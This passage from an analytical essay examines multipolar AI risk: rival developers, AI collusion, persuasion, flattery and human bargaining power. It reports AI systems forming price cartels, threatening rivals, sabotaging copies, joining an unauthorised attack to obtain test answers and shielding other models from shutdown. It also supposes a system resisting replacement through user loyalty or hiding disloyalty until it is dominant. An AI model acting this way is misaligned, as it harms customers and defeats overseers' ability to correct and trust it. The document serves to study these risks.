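| Unreleased models | One developer's are far ahead of its rivals' | Developers' best internal models score alike |
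| Computing power used for research | One owner's share rises | More owners can afford large experiments |
| Attacks on developers' computers | The leader's AI gets in faster than rivals can repair flaws | Rivals' AI finds and repairs the flaws first |

The third row is the hardest to fill in, because a developer that reveals its position helps its competitors. Pachocki (2026) accepted this when he published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the figures show how fast each is improving but not which is ahead.

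Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that none cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its systems well enough. The leader would reach each limit first and have to wait, giving the others time to close the gap. But the leader could use that time for reinforcement learning, which barely changes the loss, or to find better training methods, which would affect the loss only when it trained its next model.

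## Whether AI systems side with each other or with people

If several AI systems stay close in ability, the outcome depends heavily on how they treat each other. Yudkowsky expects them to make a deal that leaves people out. Nobody can test that prediction directly yet, but researchers have watched language models compete with other models, judge their writing, help them and sabotage them.

Systems can act alike for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

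| Cause | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incentives | Each system gains by doing what the others do | Changing the payoffs changes the behaviour |
| Shared training | Systems respond alike because they learned from similar data | They respond alike without any contact and with nothing to gain |
| Loyalty to copies | A system gives something up to help another copy of the same model | It helps a copy more than an equally useful stranger |
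| Agreement against people | Systems settle on a plan that harms the people they serve | They keep to it even when they could gain by telling those people |

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the last of these. The other three can still hurt people, but they don't show that rival systems would form a coalition against humanity.

### Sellers that keep prices high

The best-studied case is price-fixing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each model saw both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the two could not exchange messages.

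With a unit cost of $1, ordinary competition in this market would lead to a price of about $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and make about 50% more profit. The researchers ran GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. One set included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The other included repeated reminders that profit mattered most, and it led to profits close to the monopoly level.

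The models' written plans help to explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether plans to avoid price wars affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding them. The model then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents.

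Shared incentives are enough to explain these results. The models had no information that their rival was a machine, so they can't have been showing solidarity with another AI. Fish and colleagues cite a study that found similar behaviour in people. Managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut their competitors.

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models did this in a simulation with several products.

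Models that can talk to each other go further and collude explicitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

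The agents did agree on minimum prices, which would have cost customers money. But each agent was following instructions to make money for the firm it represented. Because the agents in such a cartel serve their owners, courts can fine the owners, and the owners can order the agents to stop. The coalition that Yudkowsky fears would act against the owners as well as the public.

Developers can also create this kind of behaviour by accident, and remove it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing vending businesses, but also threatened its rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed some business training and some training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

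### A preference for AI-written text

An AI shopping assistant might favour other AI systems without making any deal with them. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Human judges made the same choices without knowing who had written what. These are the results when GPT-4 wrote the AI version:

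| | Models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products is too large to dismiss easily, but only 13 people judged the items, six for each kind. The gap also depends on which model wrote the text. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, people chose them slightly more often than the models did. Some models tended to pick whichever text came first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

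Poor human writing is an unlikely explanation. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) points out that product descriptions and scientific abstracts are typically written by experts.

If the preference came from loyalty to copies, each model should have favoured its own writing most. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalysing 21,828 of the choices. After adjusting for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge liked AI text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The plausible range ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could easily be zero. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference if one existed. In 4 of 15 comparisons, the judge that most favoured a model's text was that model itself, when chance alone would give 3.

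An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues did find that models favoured their own text, by about 15 points. But the models were choosing between sources for answering a question, and a model's own text tended to repeat the answer it would have given anyway. The models may have preferred their own text simply because it matched their answers.

The most likely cause is therefore a taste in writing that models share, probably because of their training, but it could still do a lot of damage. A plumber who writes her own advertisement could lose work to one who has a chatbot write his, although both are human. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of buying AI help to avoid this disadvantage a "gate tax". If AI-run firms wrote all their own pitches and AI assistants chose among them, trade could shift away from people without any system intending it.

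### Models from different developers

A coalition of rival systems would have to include models from different companies, and these differ greatly in how readily they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

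GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in experiments where they play once. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, but new versions could behave very differently. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive versions, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

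In the last round of a ten-round game, a player can defect without being punished. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. An AI system that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would be a dangerous partner for other AI systems in a plot against people, because it might turn on them once people could no longer resist.

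The players' behaviour also depends on whether they will meet again. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas they played only once. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) examines cases where models failed to cooperate even though they could have helped others at no loss to themselves.

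These results count against the idea that AI systems already treat one another as allies. They bear less on Yudkowsky's prediction, because the players could not inspect each other's code or build a joint successor of the kind Dai describes.

### When copies want different things

Even copies of the same model can sabotage each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one Claude model had to translate a program into different programming languages. They started with no information about each other. They soon treated each other's actions as deliberate obstruction and began disabling each other's accounts and shutting down each other's work.

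The outcome of these fights depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model. In most trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight ended by force or never ended, while 98% of trials with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to step in.

The experiment is good evidence against automatic loyalty, because the copies could have shown it but sabotaged each other instead. It is also a reason for caution, because systems that get better at ending a pointless fight may also get better at making deals that people wouldn't want.

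Long and Teplica had four models repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common pot. They told some that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves, and this significantly changed how much the models cooperated. The change would suggest loyalty to copies only if the models contributed more when told they were playing themselves.

### Cooperation that nobody asked for

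In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately cooperated in an unauthorised attack on another company. This is closer to what the coalition argument describes than any pricing game, because the agents acted against their developer's wishes. But according to Anderson, they were only trying to get the answers to the test they were taking.

In *Help peer*, the programmer Sean Goedecke quotes one agent's logged reasoning. The agent wrote, "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit," then considered that a peer with more free time might find something useful to everyone. Goedecke takes this to mean that the agent did not regard another copy's task as its own and was looking for a selfish reason to help. He concludes that current models don't cooperate by default.

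One line from one agent isn't enough to establish that, but it is consistent with the fights between Claude copies. Training may also have contributed. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training agents to work under the direction of other agents, which made them more willing to defer to their peers. If so, OpenAI taught them this habit for ordinary business reasons and could teach later models to be more selective.

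Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz have also found that models sometimes try to protect other models from being shut down (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Of the four causes, loyalty or something the models picked up in training could be involved. Either would matter to people who rely on one AI system to report on another.

It is hard to know how far to trust any of these results, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It might conceal a tendency to collude, or misbehave only because the scenario seems to call for it. Anthropic also warns against reading too much into failure rates when researchers have deliberately searched for failures.

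Another problem is that most of the models were playing for points or imaginary profits. When a model turns down a few points, we learn little about what a system would do if it could secure its own survival or control of a country's power supply. A 2024 experiment with GPT-4 is also weak evidence about systems that can plan for months.

Researchers could test the coalition argument more directly by offering two companies' models a deal that benefits both models at their users' expense. They could vary how much the models stood to gain and whether the models could enforce the deal, then see whether either model told its user. This would distinguish a willingness to betray people from a willingness to cooperate, which the games mostly can't do.

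### Conventions that no agent chose

Groups of models can also settle on shared habits that nobody planned. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of one model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. In each pairing, both copies picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of only its last five meetings, and none was told that it belonged to a larger group.

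The whole group still ended up using the same letter. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter. The incentive to match explains why the agents agreed, but not which letter they chose.

In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, a single Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. By its third meeting, it picked M 56.3% of the time because it reacted differently to similar experiences with the two letters. Groups then tended to settle on M, a bias that testing one agent on its own would not have revealed.

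A few agents that never followed a convention could sometimes overturn it. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest of the group. In the easiest case it took about 2% of the group, or one agent in a group of 48. In the hardest it took 67%. An outsider trying to steer a large population of shopping agents might therefore need to control very few of them or more than half, depending on the model and the convention.

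Letters are harmless, and each group contained copies of only one model. Groups that mix models might behave differently. Agents can also split into factions. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents discussing politics sorted themselves into like-minded camps, but a single camp dominated when the researchers replaced the agents' own network with a random or fixed one. A platform's designer can therefore influence whether its agents unite.

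Agents in such discussions can agree without having influenced each other. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates real influence from three built-in biases that could also produce a consensus. Models drift towards their own default opinion, tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and lean towards the view of whoever spoke first.

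### How much people had set up

Larger and longer-running groups of AI systems look more like societies, but people have usually shaped more of their behaviour than first appears. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* describes a large online society of chatbots that formed communities around shared languages and interests. Nobody had told the chatbots to seek out similar ones, but their prompts gave them characters to play, and the researchers think the chatbots inferred from these whom they should talk to.

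The AI Village, a longer experiment, began with four agents. Kozobarich followed its agents as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. They could talk in a group chat, send email and use their own computers. People had given them these tools and a shared goal, so their teamwork shows what agents do when asked to work together, which is different from forming an alliance of their own.

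Bau Lab (2026) recorded a conversation between two live agents, Ash and Flux, that lasted about an hour until both agents ended it. A person who owned neither agent had told them to reply to each other, but someone reading only the messages might think the two had sought each other out.

### Why many systems can fail together

Even if AI systems never agree to act against people, they can all fail people at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their part of a software project. In another, agents sharing a computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own work done, but they all chose the same bad approach.

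Using different companies' models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which people are most likely to trust with important work.

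Statisticians have a simple way to show what this does to a panel of advisers. Suppose people average the estimates of *n* systems, and the errors of any two systems have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The panel is then only as reliable as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent systems.

| Correlation between errors | What 20 systems are worth | What 1,000 systems are worth |
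|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The study's 60% figure measures something different from the values in the table, so it can't be used there directly. But even a modest correlation between systems makes a large number of them worth no more than a handful of independent ones, and adding hundreds more barely helps.

The same problem makes AI systems less likely to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each of three inspectors misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one dangerous flaw in 1,000. If half of each inspector's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about 5% of dangerous flaws, or 50 times as many. Adding 17 more inspectors with the same blind spot would still leave about 5% undetected.

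Gradient Institute points out that a shared failure looks just like successful checking, because every system gives the same confident answer. It recommends that the checkers include people, fixed rules and models with truly different training, and that unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar question be treated as a warning sign.

A different kind of checker helps only if the others listen to it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, while the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among individual agents. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36% of the time. Drexler's plan for preventing collusion relies on one honest critic being able to expose a deception, but in most of these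 groups, the agents with facts supporting the right answer either kept quiet or failed to convince the rest.

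## Whether competing for trust makes AI systems trustworthy

Hanson expects competition to keep AI suppliers honest, because a supplier whose system cheats people will lose its reputation. That works if people can catch a system lying and switch to another supplier. If they can't, the system that seems honest does best, and it may seem honest by telling people what they want to hear.

### When a lie pays

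Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and a typical subscriber stays for three years, so each subscriber is worth $720. A hotel offers the assistant's maker $30 for each guest the assistant sends, although a better hotel is available at the same price. The maker loses money by recommending the worse hotel only if doing so raises the subscriber's chance of cancelling by more than about 4 percentage points (30 ÷ 720).

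A customer will cancel over bad advice only if she finds out it was bad and then goes to the trouble of leaving. If everyone who finds out leaves, a 5% chance of discovery is enough to keep the assistant honest. If leaving means losing years of saved preferences, and only one in ten of those who find out leaves, the chance of discovery has to exceed 42%.

The quality of some goods and services is much easier to check than that of others. A hotel guest learns on her first night that the walls are thin. But a patient who recovers after following an assistant's advice can't tell whether she would have recovered anyway. Economists call such advice a credence good, because buyers have to take its quality on trust even after they have used it. Much political advice is also a credence good, since a voter never sees how the economy would have done under the tax plan that parliament rejected.

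However, a few careful testers can protect people who never check, as long as at least one rival doesn't take the same commissions. If a consumer magazine exposes the hotel deal and 1% of a million subscribers leave, the maker loses 10,000 × $720, or $7.2 million.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models compete for an audience that can't check. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The procedure was the same in all three settings:

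1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, plays 20 people with different biographies. Each comments on the two messages and picks one.
3. The researchers train the first model on the message that most of the 20 preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also train it to predict the comments.
4. The trained model competes with its untrained self on new material, and GPT-4o checks the messages of both for false or harmful content.

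Nobody rewarded the models for lying, and they were instructed to stay truthful. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
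| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from the "at least 78" in the news story to 80.

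The relative changes sound more dramatic than the rates. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's fell by 28.9%, even though its posts became more popular. El and Zou report an average rise of 71% across both models and both training methods, but this average weights the two models' percentage changes equally, although Qwen started from a lower rate. Averaging the rates first gives a rise from 4.7% to 5.2%, or about 11%.

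The paper's abstract also combines results from different models and methods. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain is Llama's, with text feedback, while both increases are Qwen's, with the simpler method. Llama with text feedback produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% increase in misrepresentation. Both figures are Llama's, but they come from different methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. El and Zou left these figures unchanged in the abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The abstract is therefore an unreliable guide to how much dishonesty accompanies a given gain, but the tables still support the main finding.

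The results also suggest that models don't always win by being dishonest. In sales, Qwen trained with either method beat its untrained version barely more than half the time, yet the simpler method raised its rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%. The extra falsehoods gave it almost no advantage and may have been a side effect of learning to write like an advertisement.

### What simulated voters can show

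The 20 simulated voters see two statements and choose one. They can't look up a candidate's record or remember that the same campaign misled them last month. Unlike the subscriber in the hotel example, they can't discover a lie and leave. The experiment is therefore evidence about competition where nobody checks claims, while real elections include voters, journalists and opponents who check them.

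All 20 voters are also simulated by the same model, GPT-4o mini, so a quirk of that model can be mistaken for public opinion. El and Zou repeated the experiment with demographic profiles instead of biographies, which tests whether the results depend on how the voters are described, but not on which model simulates them.

The test with real people is more convincing. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation seems to have predicted human taste in sales copy quite well. But like the simulated shoppers, the participants never received a product, and the test didn't cover elections or social media, where most of the larger increases in disinformation occurred. A useful next experiment would let a few shoppers see the true product description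 and warn the rest.

### AI against champion debaters

Larger trials with real people suggest that lies are hard to notice in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

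| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

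The AI's main advantage was volume. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". False claims left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as true ones did. If people can't recognise false claims, a system that makes them up loses no trust during the conversation, and any penalty has to come from someone who checks the claims later.

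*Just the Facts* (2026) reports somewhat more hopeful results from conversations about conspiracy theories. Telling the AI to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments made it much less persuasive. When it only supplied relevant facts, with no instruction to persuade, belief in the theories still fell by 11.6 points. Shorter replies with about a third fewer claims worked roughly as well as long ones, so the number of claims may matter less on some subjects than on others. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, so an honest system might lose little by stating its purpose openly.

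AI can change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

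Most of this influence fades. The earlier *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. To have lasting influence, a system would have to keep talking to people, as a personal assistant does.

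### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

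On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

The subject may not have come up often, since someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gives a chatbot few openings to discuss economic policy. The result is reassuring about a company that tries to slip political opinions into everyday help, but less so about advisers whom people consult on how to vote. Small effects can also matter when one company has many users. Among 20 million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point is 200,000 people, twice as many as in the earlier example of a biased adviser.

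In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in studies, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that influencing people is harder in practice than in a study. Paid participants stay for the whole conversation, while a voter can delete a text message. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that American campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting before the 2026 midterms, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

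Campaigns also risk annoying the people they contact. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them, and reported that people penalized campaigns both for trying to persuade them and for using AI. Voters can penalize a campaign for using AI only if they know it is doing so. They can also learn to be more careful, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little preparation helped.

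If AI persuasion does become effective in elections, its suppliers may gain much of the power. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns have equal access to the best models, the companies that make those models can decide which positions the models will argue for.

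### Trust, flattery and GPT-4o

In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 46% of people said they were willing to trust AI systems. An OECD survey of 30 countries in late 2023 found that 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 24% in political parties. The surveys covered different countries and used different questions, so they don't show that people trust AI more than politicians. Trusting AI with everyday tasks is also very different from trusting it with government decisions. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, only a quarter of Europeans wanted algorithms to have some role in governing.

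AI appeals to people partly because they assume it is impartial. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages*, an article from Stanford's business school, describes experiments in which people who believed an opposing view came from an AI were more open to it, more willing to share it, and less hostile to the other side. This could help people in divided countries listen to each other. It would also help anyone who wanted to pass off a partisan message as neutral.

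Competition can reward flattery in the same way. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which flattering chatbots supported users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people did when judging the same situation. Users liked and trusted these chatbots more than ones that didn't flatter them. A company that measured trustworthiness by asking customers which model they trusted would therefore rate the flattering one higher.

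OpenAI made roughly this mistake in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering and agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that the update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to get the old model back. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

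The campaign to bring back GPT-4o is a small example of users' affection keeping a model in service longer. GPT-4o didn't organise its supporters, and OpenAI decided when to bring it back and when to retire it. But a system trying to avoid replacement could learn from the episode that loyal users can make it harder for an owner to switch a model off. The users' loyalty was also poor evidence that GPT-4o deserved trust, since many of them valued the same warmth that had turned into flattery a few months earlier.

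### AI systems in office and on the ballot

The best-known AI system with a political title is Diella, which Albania named Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in September 2025. The country's information agency had built it as a chatbot for government services, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prime Minister Edi Rama planned to gradually give it control of decisions about public contracts and promised tenders "100% free of corruption".

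Diella is at most a delegate. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, the information agency designed how it responds, and Microsoft supplies the OpenAI models behind it. When Rama played a video of Diella addressing parliament, opposition members protested so loudly that the session ended after 25 minutes, without the planned debate on the new government. One of their leaders called Diella a façade for theft.

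By January 2026, the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella were under house arrest in an investigation into rigged contracts, although prosecutors had not charged them. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) called the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency was still under investigation when Diella completed its first year in office. Rama defended the project at the United Nations that month, saying that he had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

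The allegations concern the agency's officials, and nobody has shown that Diella rigged a contract. But using software that can't take bribes offers little protection if officials can be bribed to change its instructions or the conditions of the tender. Voters also can't dismiss Diella separately from Rama's government, so they can't reward or punish it for its own record.

AI candidates have had less success, and each one had people behind it.

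| Candidate | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, New Zealand | A technology group in Wellington | The group planned to enter it in the 2020 election and renamed it Parker Politics in 2023 |
| Leader Lars, Denmark | The artists' collective Computer Lars | Its Synthetic Party hoped to run in the 2022 election but did not reach the ballot |
| AI Steve, Britain | The businessman Steve Endacott, who would have taken the seat | It came last in Brighton Pavilion in 2024, with 179 votes |
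| VIC, United States | Victor Miller, using OpenAI's ChatGPT | OpenAI cut off Miller's access, and he lost the 2024 race for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming |

Miller had promised to let VIC help him run the city. OpenAI said he had broken its rules on using its service to persuade voters. If he had won and kept his promise, OpenAI, which no one in Cheyenne had elected, could have disabled the mayor's decision-making system in the middle of his term.

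None of these systems gained a following by governing well, so they offer little evidence about whether competing for votes would make AI politicians honest. They do show how people can make a system look independent while keeping control of it.

### How long a system needs trust

A system on its way to becoming a single dominant agent needs trust only until its position is secure. Until then, one exposed lie could prevent it from becoming dominant, so it would have reason to behave impeccably, whatever it planned to do later.

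This makes its good record hard to interpret, because good conduct is informative only if a disloyal system would probably have slipped. Suppose people think a system is equally likely to be loyal or to be disloyal and waiting for its chance. If it would behave perfectly in either case, two clean years would leave the odds at 50–50. Now suppose a disloyal system had a 5% chance of giving itself away each month. It would get through two years undetected only 29% of the time (0.95²⁴), so a clean record would raise people's confidence in the system's loyalty to about 77%.

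A competing AI system that never expects to become dominant has less reason to pass up small dishonest gains, so its record may reveal more about its honesty. It also needs people's trust for as long as they can withdraw something useful to it, such as subscriptions, votes or access to their data. But if most of its income comes to depend on other AI systems, it will have more reason to keep their trust than people's, and that may require different conduct.

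An AI system's incentive to be trustworthy can also weaken when it expects few further interactions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, stopped cooperating in the last round of a game. A model that expects its developer to retire it next month has little reason to protect its own reputation. The developer still has a reputation to protect and will want to stop the model from damaging it. This safeguard works only if people know which developer is behind the model. A company that can relaunch a disgraced assistant under a new name avoids much of the damage to its reputation.

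Governments can make honesty more profitable without deciding which systems deserve trust. They could fund independent testers, require assistants to disclose commissions, and give people the right to take their saved preferences to a rival. In the hotel example, if easier switching led half the people who discovered the deception to leave, instead of one in ten, the chance of discovery needed to make deception unprofitable would fall from 42% to about 8%.

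## Whether people keep bargaining power when AI systems do the work

People can put pressure on an AI system by withdrawing their trust only if the system depends on them for something. An AI-run shop loses income when its human customers leave, but an AI-run mine that sells ore to robot factories may hardly be affected. How much control people keep therefore depends on what they can still withhold from AI systems and their owners, and on whether they can do so without too much harm to themselves.

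### What people could refuse

| What people could withhold | The threat is credible when | It weakens when |
|---|---|---|
| Work | An essential job still needs people, and they can afford to stop | AI can take over the job, or the strikers' money runs out first |
| Purchases | Firms earn most of their money from people, who can buy elsewhere | Firms sell mainly to each other |
| Votes | Officials and police carry out what voters decide | AI systems staff the security forces or shape what voters believe |
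| Legal recognition | AI systems rely on courts to enforce their contracts | They enforce deals themselves, or another country recognises them |
| Property | AI systems need particular land, data or companies, and the owners can refuse to sell | Owners have to sell to live, or nobody enforces their title |
| Energy and chips | People run the power stations and chip factories and can cut off one user | Robots run them, or hospitals depend on the system people want to cut off |

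When there are several AI systems, people can carry out some of these threats with less harm to themselves. Cutting power to a system that ran all of a country's deliveries would empty the shops, but if four systems shared the work, people could cut off one and offer its electricity to the other three. Even a little leverage can matter in a close contest, as when people held 4 of 100 units of power and two large systems were nearly tied.

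Rivalry between governments weakens people's bargaining power. If a country denies an AI system legal recognition or electricity, the system's owner may move to a neighbouring country that offers both. Granting recognition, as the proposals for AI property rights would, also gives up some of that power, though courts could later withdraw recognition from a system that broke the rules.

The threats also differ in how quickly they work. Refusing to sell a system new chips slows its growth but leaves its existing chips running for years, while cutting its electricity works at once. Few people can make all six threats, since someone like a nurse may have a job and a vote but no way to turn off a data centre.

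### When a strike still works

A strike's power depends less on how much of the work people do than on whether the rest of the work can continue without them. If AI does 95% of the work at a port but only people can certify the cranes as safe, a few dozen inspectors can close it by striking.

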